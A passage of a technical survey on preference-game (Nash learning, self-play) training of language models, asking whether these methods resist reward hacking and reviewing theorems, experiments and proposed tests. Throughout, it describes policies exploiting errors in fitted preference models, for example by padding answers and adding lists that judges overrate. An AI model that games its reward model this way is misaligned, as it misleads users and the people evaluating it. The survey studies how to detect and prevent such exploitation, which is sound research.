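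Suppose that the starting model gives an exploit h once in a thousand answers, and that P̂ rates h above every other response. Best-of-Nash answers h whenever h is among the N samples, because h then beats every other candidate. The probability of this rises from 6 percent with 64 samples to 63 percent with 1,000, and it is the same for Best-of-N with a reward model that scores h highest.

Their theory leads to the same conclusion and is better evidence for it than the remark about single numbers. Unlike the convergence theorems for Nash-MD or SPPO, the theorem for Best-of-Nash bounds the duality gap under true preferences. With enough samples, the gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the root-mean-square error of P̂ on pairs of answers from the starting model and C is the largest coverage of any policy. If the rarest answer has a probability of one in a million, C is a million, and the bound excludes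 nothing unless ε is below about one in three million.

They also prove that no algorithm working only from P̂ and samples can do much better in the worst case. Their construction has K equally likely responses. P̂ gives y₁ a small advantage over each of the others, which tie among themselves. Two populations are compatible with this P̂. In one, people favour y₁ over y₂ even more strongly than P̂ predicts, and in the other they favour y₂ over y₁. An algorithm given only P̂ cannot distinguish the two populations.

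At the largest error the theorem covers, the equilibrium of P̂ is to always answer y₁, which loses to y₂ two times in three in the second population. The root-mean-square error behind this loss is √2/(3K), or about 0.05 percentage points when there are 1,000 responses. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that their methods may inherit the biases of P̂ where it is a poor proxy for human preferences.

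Other work from 2025 and 2026 also contrasts scores with preferences. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker model against a defender model and presents pairwise preferences as a way to avoid weaknesses that leave scores open to reward hacking. One of its training losses follows the derivation of direct preference optimization, which assumes the Bradley-Terry model, while another drops that assumption. With the first loss, the pairwise signal still implies one score per response, so any protection the method offers cannot come from abandoning scores.

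*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes reward hacking to scalar reward models and proposes a reward with several dimensions, which can represent preference cycles. It also monitors how the variance across those dimensions changes during training. When the change passes a threshold, the system reweights the dimensions and tightens the limit on how far the policy can move. The monitor is a sensible precaution, but including it implies that the richer preference signal does not prevent hacking by itself. The monitor also relies on the model's own outputs, so it could miss an exploit that leaves the variance pattern unchanged.

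The idea that scores are easier to hack has some basis, because win probabilities are capped at 1 and fitted scores are not, which matters under a KL penalty. But a developer can get the same cap from a Bradley-Terry model by rewarding the policy with win probabilities computed from the model's scores. A pairwise model may also judge better because it reads both answers side by side. Either benefit would reduce some errors whether or not training reaches an equilibrium.

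Some papers credit the KL penalty instead. Wu and colleagues say that in ordinary RLHF, staying close to the reference policy can mitigate reward hacking "to some extent". Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) apply Nash learning to image generators in *Towards General Preference Alignment*. They say that staying close to the previous policy makes training stable, while staying close to the reference policy "acts as an anchor that mitigates reward hacking". These careful claims give no reason to prefer a game, because reward maximization normally has the same penalty.

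Several later authors reject the stronger reading. Formenti and colleagues cite Gupta and colleagues' work on preference hacking to say that general preference models "remain vulnerable", and add that a policy will exploit an evaluator's errors "especially when the evaluator is fitted offline and held fixed throughout". Ahmed and colleagues object that Nash learning and similar methods treat the learned preferences "as a fixed ground truth", which makes them brittle when labels are noisy or when the people giving feedback change. All three groups propose their own alternatives, so they have an interest in the criticism, but their point follows from the definition of the game and does not depend on their experiments.

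### Questions to ask of a robustness claim

A reader who meets a claim that a Nash method resists reward hacking can learn most of what matters from a few questions.

- Who or what decides each comparison during training? If a fitted model does, "unbeatable" means unbeatable according to that model.
- Do new human labels arrive while the policy trains, and do they cover the responses that the policy has started to favour?
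- Does the guarantee include a term for the difference between P̂ and P\*? If it does, how large is the coverage factor that multiplies it?
- What is the method robust to? A policy can tolerate new opponents, noisy raters and a changing mix of annotators and still be wrong wherever P̂ is wrong.
- Would ordinary reward maximization gain as much from the same KL penalty, the same fresh samples or the same cap on rewards?
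- Did the authors test the method on a preference model with a known flaw, and did people or an independent judge assess the result?
- Do the authors claim that the method avoids hacking, or only that it might?

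## What experiments with Nash and self-play training show

When a policy exploits the preference model P̂, it wins more of its comparisons under P̂ as training goes on, while people choose its answers less often. Researchers can measure the win rate under P̂ directly, but studies of preference games on language models mostly use a larger language model as the judge instead of people. How much their results show about exploitation therefore depends on whether the judge shares the errors of P̂. The trained policies are also small by current standards, with fewer than ten billion parameters, and most date from 2023 to 2025.

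### Longer answers and more lists

Gupta and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. They trained a Nash method, a reward maximizer and direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same human labels, and then examined the answers as well as the win rates. They used two tasks:

- *Summarization.* The policy, with 770 million parameters, writes short summaries of Reddit posts. The preference model and the reward model have 3 billion parameters each. Developers often make these models larger than the policy as a precaution against hacking.
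- *Helpfulness.* The policy writes the assistant's next turn in a dialogue. All the models are versions of Google's PaLM with 8 billion parameters.

Gupta and colleagues used Nash-EMA as their Nash method. In Nash-EMA, the policy plays against a model whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's own past parameters. Munos and colleagues introduced it alongside Nash-MD, and in their experiments it lost to the better versions of Nash-MD. As their reward maximizer, Gupta and colleagues used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises the probability of responses with high scores. They also trained policies with two methods of their own, P3O and PRPO, which are *pessimistic*, meaning that they let an adversary change the fitted preferences during training.

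Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each policy's answers with the starting model's, judging every pair in both orders so that position could not affect the outcome. For the three ordinary methods, Gupta and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the one that gave the best judged results, so the judge's ratings helped determine how strongly each method was restrained before the final comparison. For helpfulness, they chose a penalty of 10 for DPO but 0.001 or less for REINFORCE and Nash-EMA. With a penalty τ that small, the limit of e^(1/τ) on how much more likely a response can become has no practical effect on Nash-EMA.

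| Method | Judged quality | Summaries | Helpfulness answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | fell substantially with long training | longer than in the data | close to the starting model |
| REINFORCE | levelled off below the pessimistic methods | longer than in the data | 40–50% longer than the pessimistic methods', nearly all lists |
| Nash-EMA | levelled off below the pessimistic methods on summarization, matched them on helpfulness | longer than in the data | 40–50% longer than the pessimistic methods', over half lists |

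Playing against an opponent did not stop Nash-EMA from drifting toward longer responses and more lists, which earlier work had identified as common hacks on these tasks. Nash-EMA produced fewer lists than REINFORCE, but the game may not be the reason, because the two methods also differ in their fitted model and penalty, and Nash-EMA's payoff cannot exceed 1.

One sample dialogue shows the drift. The user has asked about the largest lake in the world, received a link to photographs and said thank you. The starting model answers "You're welcome." Nash-EMA answers with about 85 words on the Caspian Sea and does not acknowledge the thanks. Gupta and colleagues describe their samples as cherry-picked, so this one does not show how common the problem is.

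A longer answer is not necessarily worse. For a post by a runner with sore knees, the Nash-EMA summary has 61 words and the P3O summary has 22. Only the longer one mentions that the writer recently had a baby, a detail some readers would want. Calling the extra length exploitation requires knowing what people prefer, which the study measured only through Gemini.

### How the judge's instructions changed the ranking

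For summaries, the judge's prompt described a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries". For helpfulness, it asked only which response was more helpful. Nash-EMA did worse than the pessimistic methods on summaries, where the prompt favoured brevity, and about as well as them on helpfulness.

Gupta and colleagues then had Gemini judge the helpfulness answers again, with a prompt describing a rater who wants help without excess wording. Under the original prompt, Nash-EMA was the only ordinary method that the pessimistic methods did not beat in direct comparisons. Under the new prompt, they clearly beat it, and REINFORCE also did much worse, although the policies had not changed. Gupta and colleagues attribute Nash-EMA's earlier success partly to Gemini and the preference model both favouring long answers full of lists.

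The same caution applies to the summarization result. Part of the gap between Nash-EMA and the pessimistic methods may come from the instruction to favour very short summaries, a preference that the people who labelled the training data may not have shared. The average length of the summaries they preferred is better evidence. P3O and PRPO settled near that average, while the other three methods produced much longer summaries. This evidence is also incomplete, because the labellers could only choose between the summaries they saw and might have liked longer ones.

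The training curves give the clearest sign of exploitation, though for REINFORCE rather than Nash-EMA. Every method improved steadily under the models used in training, and REINFORCE did better than the pessimistic methods, but Gemini ranked the pessimistic methods above REINFORCE. On summarization with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.001, REINFORCE won nearly all of its comparisons under its own reward model while its win rate under Gemini kept falling. At the penalty chosen for Nash-EMA, its judged quality on summarization levelled off instead of collapsing.

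KL divergence from the starting model gave no clear warning. According to the study's main text, REINFORCE stayed closer to the starting model than the pessimistic methods did on summarization, although its summaries had grown longer. A caption in the appendix gives the opposite order. If the main text is right, a developer who monitored only KL divergence would have wrongly suspected the pessimistic policies.

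### The PaLM 2 comparison

Munos and colleagues had compared their 14 policies on the same summarization task, with a policy and a preference model of similar size. They evaluated every pair of policies twice, once using the training preference model with the KL penalties included (1,000 comparisons per pair) and once using PaLM 2 Large as judge (2,000 comparisons per pair). The 95 percent margins of error are at most about 3 percentage points for the first evaluation and 2 for the second.

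With PaLM 2 as the judge, every trained policy beat the starting model in at least 94 percent of comparisons, and ordinary RLHF had the highest win rate, at 99 percent. Because these rates are all close to 100 percent, comparisons with the RLHF policy are more revealing. In the table, the opponent's weight on the starting model is the mixing parameter of Nash-MD, where 0 is pure self-play and 1 means training only to beat the starting model.

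| Opponent's weight on the starting model | Win rate over RLHF, training measure | Win rate over RLHF, PaLM 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 74.1% | 48.9% | 25 |
| 0.125 | 76.9% | 59.8% | 17 |
| 0.25 | 75.2% | 51.9% | 23 |
| 0.375 | 74.4% | 56.1% | 18 |
| 0.5 | 66.1% | 50.1% | 16 |
| 0.625 | 45.0% | 43.6% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 28.4% | 6 |
| 1 (starting model only) | 16.7% | 14.8% | 2 |

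Self-play beats RLHF three times in four according to the preference model used in training, but the two are tied when PaLM 2 is the judge. Some difference between the two measures is natural, because the RLHF policy was optimized for a separate reward model and the other policies for the preference model that scores them here. But the policy trained only against the starting model was also optimized for that preference model, and the two measures nearly agree on its performance. The difference is large only for the policies trained against stronger opponents.

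The KL penalties probably do not explain this. To account for all 25 points for self-play, the RLHF policy's divergence from the starting model would have to exceed the self-play policy's by about 31, which is very large for a short summary. The penalties also favour whichever policy stays closest to the starting model, presumably the one trained against the starting model alone, yet that policy's difference is among the smallest.

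The pattern looks like an early stage of over-optimization, in which P̂ overstates a policy's strength more as training optimizes more strongly for P̂. The self-play policy still won 98 percent of PaLM 2's comparisons with the starting model, so this is not full exploitation. The policy trained with a weight of 0.125 beat pure self-play in 59 percent of PaLM 2's comparisons, and it lost less of its apparent advantage over RLHF when the judge changed.

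Munos and colleagues suspected "preference hacking" in the policy trained only to beat the starting model. Because it performed poorly against all the other opponents, they suggest that it may have overfitted to that one. The win rates do not fit this explanation well. A policy that had found exploits against the starting model should have a high win rate over it on the training measure and a lower one under the judge. This policy won 93 percent on the training measure and 94 percent under the judge, and self-play won 98 percent on both. The weak pressure from an easily beaten opponent, described earlier, explains the policy's poor performance against the others more simply.

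These results don't show whether Nash learning is better or worse than RLHF, and Munos and colleagues say that was not the aim of the experiments. They used the same settings for all the Nash algorithms without much tuning and describe the work as a proof of concept. Their best policy won 60 percent of its comparisons with RLHF when evaluated by PaLM 2, but a better reward model or more tuning might have changed that.

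### Self-play with a small preference model

Later self-play studies report their results mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo writes the opposing answers and judges the comparisons. Its *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. This adjustment removes much of the benefit of padding but does not correct for lists, a confident tone or flattery.

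Wu and colleagues trained SPPO on 60,000 prompts, using PairRM to pick the winners in all three rounds. Training raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate by more than 11 points, to 28.5 percent. The model trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 38.8 percent. Optimizing against the small PairRM model therefore improved much larger policies, at least for a few rounds and as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

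In the same study, Wu and colleagues report that iterative versions of DPO and IPO tend to get worse on other benchmarks as training raises their PairRM scores, whereas SPPO improves consistently. They present this as a strength of SPPO, and it may be one. But iterative IPO, as explained earlier, also seeks the equilibrium of a preference game. Since the two methods were trained with the same fixed preference model and behaved differently, the equilibrium itself probably did not keep SPPO from declining. The loss function and the small number of rounds are more likely explanations.

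In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested SPPO with one term added to its loss, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They warn that self-play without such a penalty is prone to over-optimization, especially when the preference model is inaccurate, and they cite the size of PairRM as a reason to expect errors.

| Starting model | SPPO | SPPO with a penalty | Gain in points |
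|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.4% | 6.9 |
| Llama 8B | 38.8% | 43.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemma | 50.5% | 51.8% | 1.3 |

These gains are in length-controlled win rates. If PairRM had been accurate on all the responses the policy produced during training, a penalty should have limited the policy's improvement. The gains suggest that after three rounds SPPO had gone past the point where PairRM's judgments were useful, and that some of the starting model's behavior was still worth keeping. But a penalty can make training more stable, which would raise scores even with a perfect preference model. Its strength is also an extra setting to tune, which gives the method more chances to do well on a benchmark.

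The kind of KL penalty affected answer length. Tang and colleagues call the usual penalty reverse KL. Forward KL instead averages over the starting model's responses, so it penalizes the policy for making them unlikely. On both Mistral and Llama, a stronger forward penalty made answers shorter. Reverse KL significantly raised the raw win rate, which is not corrected for length. On Mistral, combining the two penalties gave the largest improvement. The effect of forward KL suggests that weakly penalized self-play changes answer length, among other things.

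### Training and judging with the same model family

Direct Nash Optimization used GPT-4 to judge the comparisons, a far stronger source of preferences than PairRM. Rosset and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7 to 33 percent, which they describe as the best result for a model of that size at the time. They also report that sample answers became clearer and denser in information over successive rounds.

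A version of GPT-4 also judged the final benchmark, so a policy that learned what GPT-4 likes would do well whether or not people like the same things. Rosset and colleagues note that benchmark win rates correlate at 0.93 to 0.98 with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers. That correlation makes the benchmark credible for comparing models in general, but it is weaker evidence about a model trained on GPT-4's preferences, because such training could raise the benchmark score without raising the score from human voters.

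The practical version of the method is also further from a preference game than the theoretical version. According to Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 gave each response a numerical score, the scores determined the training pairs, and the policy learned from those pairs through the DPO loss. Such scores cannot produce preference cycles, so the 26-point gain did not depend on representing intransitive preferences.

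### What a judge with the same taste cannot detect

A small calculation shows how much of P̂'s bias a judge must share before it misses an exploit. Suppose a trained policy writes longer answers than the starting model, and the extra text is padding. People mildly dislike the padding, so the log-odds that they choose the trained policy are −0.3, a win rate of 43 percent. P̂ judges the content as people do but adds 1 to the log-odds for the extra length, which gives 0.7, a win rate of 67 percent. The judge also adds some bonus for length. For comparison, suppose a second policy's answers are equally long but the extra text is useful, so the log-odds that people choose it over the starting model are +0.3.

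| Judge's bonus for the extra length | Judged win rate, padded answers | Judged win rate, useful extra text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (same as P̂) | 67% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 57% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 65% |
| 0 (same as people) | 43% | 57% |
| −0.5 (told to favour concision) | 31% | 45% |

Any judge with a bonus above 0.3 rates the padded policy as better than the starting model. That threshold is less than a third of the bias in P̂, so a judge much less biased than P̂ can still miss the exploitation completely. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because a larger sample only estimates the judge's biased preference more precisely.

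A judge that penalizes length is no safer. In the last row, the judge correctly rejects the padding but also rejects the useful answers, which people prefer. The reversal that Gupta and colleagues found with their second prompt therefore shows that Nash-EMA's good result depended on how the judge treated length, but it does not establish how many of the long answers people would have disliked.

Agreement between P̂ and a judge is therefore only weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting P̂, but if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. For REINFORCE on summarization, the two disagreed strongly, and the win rate fell under an independent judge, which is hard to explain unless the policy exploited the reward model to some extent.

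The judge and P̂ are likely to share tastes whenever they learned from similar material. Munos and colleagues told their judge, PaLM 2, to act as an expert summary rater, the same instruction they had used to initialize their preference model. The preference model is much smaller, comes from a different family and was then trained on human labels, but any habit that the shared instruction encourages could still appear in both models.

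### Measuring against a known preference

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing P\* themselves. They treat a fixed function, such as a large preference model or a written rule, as the true preference, often called the *gold* preference. They sample labels from it, fit a smaller P̂ to those labels and train policies against P̂ alone. They can then compute the win rate under both P̂ and P\* at every stage without a separate judge.

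*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) reports experiments that use a reward model fitted to preferences, without a game, and track each policy's performance under both the fitted reward and the true one. In ordinary training, with or without a KL penalty, the two performance measures moved in opposite directions in multiple cases. They moved together when the algorithm restricted the policy to actions that the data supported.

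The closest experiment for preference games is a toy one by Gupta and colleagues. They fixed the true preferences among three responses, sampled 500 labelled pairs and computed the equilibrium of the fitted preferences by exhaustive search. The response y₃ appeared in the data between 0 and 20 percent of the time. They illustrate the cyclic game described earlier, in which y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each 72.5 percent of the time.

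If y₃ makes up 1 percent of the data, 500 pairs include about five comparisons of y₃ with each of the other responses. y₃ is worse than y₂ and has a true win rate of 27.5 percent against it, but it still wins at least three of their five comparisons about 13 percent of the time. It wins at least three of five against y₁ about 87 percent of the time. Both happen in about one dataset in nine. The fitted preferences then make y₃ a Condorcet winner, and the ordinary equilibrium policy always outputs y₃.

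Gupta and colleagues averaged results over ten random datasets for each setting. Their restricted pessimistic method performed well when y₃ was rare and truly inferior. When people actually favoured y₃, even a few labels could be enough for the ordinary equilibrium to perform well. The experiment establishes the mechanism under a known P\*, but it has only three responses and no neural network. It also has no reward maximizer, so it cannot show whether the game does better or worse than ordinary RLHF.

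A full test would separate two choices that existing comparisons mix together, the type of fitted model and the type of opponent.

| | Fixed opponent | Self-play opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model (one score per response) | ordinary RLHF | self-play on win probabilities computed from scores |
| Pairwise preference model | training to beat the starting model | Nash-MD, Nash-EMA, SPPO |

Munos et al. and Gupta et al. both compare RLHF with a Nash method. This comparison changes two things at once: the type of model (reward or preference) and how the policy is trained against it. Training all four combinations on labels from the same gold preference would show which change matters. The combinations that use a reward model should be trained both with and without a cap on the reward.

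Researchers would also have to vary how hard each version optimizes, by changing the KL penalty and the number of steps. They should compare policies at equal distance from the starting model, not at equal τ, because the same τ restrains optimization of large scores much less than optimization of win probabilities. If the game gave protection, the gold win rate of the self-play policies would start to fall later than that of the others. The theory described earlier gives no reason to expect this for a Bradley-Terry model.

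Experimenters could sharpen the test by adding a fixed bonus for lists to an otherwise accurate P̂ and then measuring how often each policy writes lists that the gold preference does not reward. The right answer would be known in advance, so the result would not depend on anyone's view of whether lists are good.

If the gold preference is a model from the same pretrained family as P̂, the two may share errors, and the experiment will understate how much a policy can exploit P̂ in real use. A written rule avoids this problem but is a cruder stand-in for human taste. A small human evaluation would partly make up for these weaknesses. It takes about 400 comparisons to tell a 45 percent win rate from an even split, which is feasible for the final policy of each version.

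## Games that account for errors in the preference model

A preference game can protect against errors in P̂ only if its payoffs depend on what P̂ may have got wrong. The usual way to arrange this is to let the opponent also pick the preference model that decides the comparison, from an uncertainty set U of models that fit the labels well enough. The trained policy solves

arg max over π of (min over π′ of (min over P in U of P(π ≻ π′)))

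Gupta and colleagues define U as the set of all preference models whose average loss on the labelled comparisons is at most a constant c above the loss of P̂. The models in U nearly agree with P̂ on pairs with many labels, but a flexible enough model in U can give any probability on pairs with no labels.

The policy now has to do well under every model in U at once, which is the order of quantifiers that the ordinary equilibrium theorem lacks. Let V be the value of this objective, leaving out KL penalties. If U contains the true preferences P\*, then for every rival policy π′

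P\*(π ≻ π′) ≥ V

because the left-hand side is one of the cases that the two minimums already cover. V can't exceed 1/2, the value of the ordinary game, and it falls when the labels leave a lot open. If U contains only P̂, the objective is the ordinary game again.

### A response that nobody compared

Gupta and colleagues show that this objective can backfire in an example with three responses and no KL penalty. The labels establish that y₁ always beats y₂. No labelled comparison includes y₃, so the models in U can give y₃ any win probability against the other two.

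Let a policy give y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities a, b and c. For any one preference model, some single response is a best reply, so three cases are enough:

- If the opponent answers y₁, the worst model for the policy is one in which y₁ always beats y₃. The policy earns a/2.
- If the opponent answers y₂, the worst model is one in which y₂ always beats y₃. The policy earns a + b/2.
- If the opponent answers y₃, the worst model is one in which y₃ beats both of the others. The policy earns c/2.

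Since a and c add up to at most 1, a/2 and c/2 cannot both exceed 1/4. The best choice is a = c = 1/2, which gives V = 1/4. Half of the policy's answers are now the response that no label covers. Always answering y₁ would guarantee nothing, because the opponent could answer y₃ under a model in which y₃ always wins.

Pessimism about a reward model does not have this effect. The adversary picks low scores for unfamiliar responses, so a policy that maximizes the score avoids them. In the game, the opponent can also give the unfamiliar response y₃, and the adversary rates it highly when it comes from the opponent and poorly when it comes from the policy.

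Suppose that people choose y₁ over y₃ with probability γ. A policy that always answers y₁ then beats the pessimistic policy with probability 1/4 + γ/2, so up to 75 percent of the time. (The paper's text has 1/2 + γ/2, which does not match its own payoffs.) The pessimistic policy can lose more often when there are more unseen responses. With 99 of them instead of one, the same calculation gives y₁ and each unseen response a share of 1 percent, and V drops to 0.5 percent. If people dislike all the unseen responses, always answering y₁ beats the pessimistic policy 99.5 percent of the time.

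### Restricting the opponent to covered responses

To remedy this, Gupta and colleagues let the opponent use only responses that the labels cover. In the example, the opponent can answer only y₁ or y₂. A policy that always answers y₁ is then guaranteed a score of 1/2. Any use of y₂ or y₃ lowers the guarantee, because an opponent that answers y₁ still limits the policy's score to a/2.

Nobody can list the permitted responses of a language model, so the general definition uses disagreement within U. The disagreement between two models in U is the average squared difference between their predictions over pairs of responses. A set of policies is *covered* with constant C if, for any two policies in the set and any two models in U, the models' disagreement on pairs of responses from the two policies is at most C times their disagreement on pairs from the data policy D. A set qualifies if none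 of its policies gives any response more than √C times as often as D. A set whose policies give unlabelled responses can also qualify, if labels on similar responses make the models in U agree about them.

Let ε be the largest average absolute difference between any two models in U, again over pairs of responses from D. If U contains P\*, the restricted pessimistic policy π_R satisfies

P\*(π_R ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε) for every covered policy π′

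The proof compares π_R with σ, the equilibrium policy of the game in which people decide the comparisons and both players must use covered policies.

1. Since P\* is in U, the true win rate of π_R against a covered rival is at least its worst case over U.
2. No policy has a better worst case than π_R, so this worst case is at least as good as that of σ.
3. Under P\*, σ wins at least half of its comparisons with covered rivals. Under another model in U, it can do worse only by as much as that model and P\* disagree. Coverage limits the disagreement to √C times its root-mean-square size on responses from D.
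4. The square of a difference between two probabilities never exceeds the difference itself, so the root-mean-square size is at most √ε. ∎

These steps give 1/2 − √(Cε). The published proof uses another measure of distance between distributions, which loses a factor of two.

Either version needs a small ε. With C = 100, which allows policies up to ten times as likely as D to give any particular response, the published bound guarantees a 40 percent win rate if ε is 0.000025 and nothing once ε reaches 0.000625. The bound also doesn't apply to uncovered rivals, so if people in fact always preferred y₃, the restricted policy would lose every comparison with it.

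### P3O step by step

P3O, short for pessimistic preference-based policy optimization, is the practical version of the restricted objective. Gupta and colleagues reach it through three substitutions.

- In place of the coverage constraint, a KL penalty holds the opponent near both μ and the data policy D. A weight α sets how much of the penalty refers to D.
- With that penalty, the opponent's best reply has an exact formula, but training against it requires the logarithm of an average over responses, which small batches estimate with a bias. P3O instead uses a moving average of the policy's own past versions, blended with D. This turns the objective into an upper bound on the original, and raising an upper bound does not always raise what lies beneath it.
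- In place of the set U, a second penalty of strength λ charges the preference model P for departing from P̂ on pairs of responses from D.

The result is a game between a policy π, which raises the following quantity, and a preference model P, which lowers it:

P(π ≻ m) − τ KL(π, μ) + λ KL_D(P̂, P)

Here m is the blended opponent. (The paper prints the last term with a minus sign. Taken literally, that would reward P for contradicting the labels.) Training starts with π = μ and P = P̂ and repeats five steps:

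1. Build the opponent, m(y) ∝ π̄(y)^(1−α) · D(y)^α, where π̄ is the moving average of past policies.
2. Sample responses from π and m, and estimate the objective with the current P.
3. Change π by one gradient step that raises the objective.
4. Change P by one gradient step that lowers it.
5. Move π̄ slightly toward π. The experiments moved it by 0.25 percent per step, so π̄ mostly reflects the last 400 steps or so.

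Step 4, which ordinary self-play does not have, lowers the win probability of the policy's current responses. The λ penalty resists this change only where labelled responses are common.

In the earlier example, P̂ gives an exploit h a 95 percent chance of beating an honest response g. Suppose the policy always answers h, the opponent answers g half the time, and P can freely change only the probability that h beats g. With λ at 32, the value used for summarization, the adversary's best choice depends on how often h appears among the labelled responses.

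| Share of h among labelled responses | Adversary's choice of P(h ≻ g) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 1% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 12% |
| One in a million | 0.01% |

The exploit h keeps its advantage where labels are plentiful, but P̂ would probably not have made the mistake there. Where labels are scarce, h loses its advantage, so the policy has a reason to drop it. A rare response that people actually prefer 95 percent of the time loses its advantage in the same way. The adjustments in a real run are also less clean than in the table, because a neural network can't change one prediction without affecting others.

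A variant called PRPO replaces the pairwise model with a Bradley-Terry model, and the adversary then changes the scores.

The theorem does not cover the version that produced the language-model results. In those runs, α was 0, because μ and D were similar, and τ was 0.00001, too small to restrain either player. The opponent was in effect a moving average of the policy, as in Nash-EMA, and the main difference from Nash-EMA was that P could change. The shorter answers and better judge ratings described earlier are therefore fair evidence that an adversarial preference model helps, but they don't test the theorem.

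### Robust Nash Alignment

Ahmed and colleagues define the uncertainty set as a ball of radius ρ around P̂. For each pair of responses, they compute the KL divergence between a candidate model's prediction and that of P̂. The set contains every model for which these divergences, summed over all pairs, total at most ρ. The adversary can concentrate all of the allowed divergence on one comparison or spread it over many.

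The changes the budget allows depend on how confident P̂ is. Moving a prediction from 1/2 + S to an even split uses −½ log(1 − 4S²) of the budget.

| Prediction of P̂ | Cost of moving it to 50% |
|---|---|
| 53% | 0.002 |
| 60% | 0.020 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.83 |

This suits the problem the method was designed for, a policy that rests on slim margins. It suits confident mistakes much less well, because reversing a confident prediction takes a large radius even if no label supports the prediction. When P̂ gives h a 95 percent chance of being chosen and people choose it 5 percent of the time, the ball contains the true preferences only if ρ is at least 2.65, while the largest training radius in the main experiments is 0.4. The label-based set that Gupta and colleagues use does not restrict the reversal of unlabelled comparisons.

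The objective is hard to solve directly. After substituting the opponent's best reply, the adversary has to minimize a concave function over a convex set, which is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve a *proxy game* with four players:

- the policy π that they want to train, which maximizes the payoff;
- a competing policy ν, which minimizes it;
- the preference model P, which also minimizes it;
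- a multiplier γ, which maximizes it and sets the price of leaving the ball.

The payoff is

P(π ≻ ν) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(ν, μ) + γ (KL(P, P̂) − ρ)

If P leaves the ball, the last term becomes positive, and γ rises until P gains nothing by leaving. All four players update simultaneously, each using twice its current gradient minus its previous one, a standard way to keep such games from cycling.

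For a finite list of responses, the proxy never exceeds the robust value by more than a small truncation error, so it is a conservative estimate. After T steps, the policy averaged over training is within O(1/√T) + ργ_min of the best achievable worst case, where γ_min is the smallest multiplier allowed. The convergence proof requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4τ), so the second term is at least ρ/(4τ) and does not shrink with more training. With τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the settings in one of the paper's tests, the second term is at least 1, which is the entire range of a win rate. The term disappears under the stronger assumption that the best multiplier always lies inside the permitted interval.

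The tests compare the method with Nash-MD at three scales. The smallest uses 60 invented prompts, each with three responses that form a cycle with one margin of 1.5 to 4 percentage points and two of 25 to 40 points. When the radius used in training matched the radius used in evaluation, the robust policy had a better worst case than the fixed-P̂ baseline on all 60 prompts. The average gain was 0.016 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.049 at 0.4, on a scale where a win is worth 1. Ahmed and colleagues describe the wide margins as out of the adversary's reach, but a radius of only 0.14 is enough to erase a 25-point margin, so some of the gain at larger radii may come from hedging against changes to the wide margins too.

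The next test reranks eight candidate continuations for each of 8,000 film-review prompts. It simulates three groups of annotators, who prefer detailed, concise and balanced text respectively. P̂ weights the groups equally, and the perturbations change those weights. For every combination of training and evaluation radius, the robust policy won at least half of its comparisons with Nash-MD under 77 percent or more of the sampled mixtures. The test measures resilience to a change in who gives the feedback, but it does not include a response that P̂ overrates and all three groups dislike.

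In the largest test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to summarize Reddit posts with PairRM as P̂. Three other language models then judged responses to 1,000 prompts. Across the two training radii and three judges, the robust policy won between 58 and 73 percent of the time against Nash-MD in five of the six comparisons and 49 percent in the sixth. This is the most relevant of the three tests because the judges took no part in training, though language models can have similar preferences to PairRM. Neither radius was best for every judge.

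Ahmed and colleagues state that the experiments "illustrate the method and verify no guarantee". Their language-model version falls outside the theorem's conditions because it samples single pairs of responses instead of updating a full table. The robust training in the smallest test also falls outside those conditions.

### Risk within a fixed preference model

Robustness can also mean guarding against bad outcomes rather than errors in the preference model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) points out that responses with the same average win rate can have very different results. One may beat every rival 60 percent of the time, while another always beats some rivals and never beats the rest. The paper's *risk-sensitive preference games* replace the average over the opponent's responses with a risk measure from mathematical finance.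 A common choice averages only the worst outcomes.

Such measures usually break the constant-sum property that makes self-play possible. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the part self-play needs survives if adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measure. With a KL penalty, the game then has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy:

π\*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(risk-adjusted win rate of y against π\* / τ)

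They report better safety results with no significant loss in preference win rate.

P̂ still supplies every win probability in this formula, so the formula can still favour an exploit. Suppose P̂ gives the exploit h a 95 percent chance against every rival. Its risk-adjusted win rate is then also 95 percent, because its chances don't vary. An honest response that wins 80 percent of the time against half of its rivals and 20 percent against the other half averages 50 percent, but its risk-adjusted rate is 20 percent if only the worst half counts. With τ at 0.1 and the same opponent, the risk adjustment increases the factor favouring h over the honest response from about 90 to about 1,800.

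The framework can also apply a risk measure across groups of annotators. This would help if the preference model predicts that some group would disfavor the responses that exploit it.

### Searching for comparisons to label

The games so far are designed to limit the damage from errors in P̂. Formenti and colleagues instead use a game to find the errors so that people can correct them. They use the variance among the predictions of the five preference models described earlier as a stand-in for error. A policy called the Leader answers a prompt. A second policy, the Follower, reads the prompt and the answer and writes an alternative that makes the five predictions vary as much as possible. The Leader learns to give answers that make this difficult. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves after seeing the other's move.

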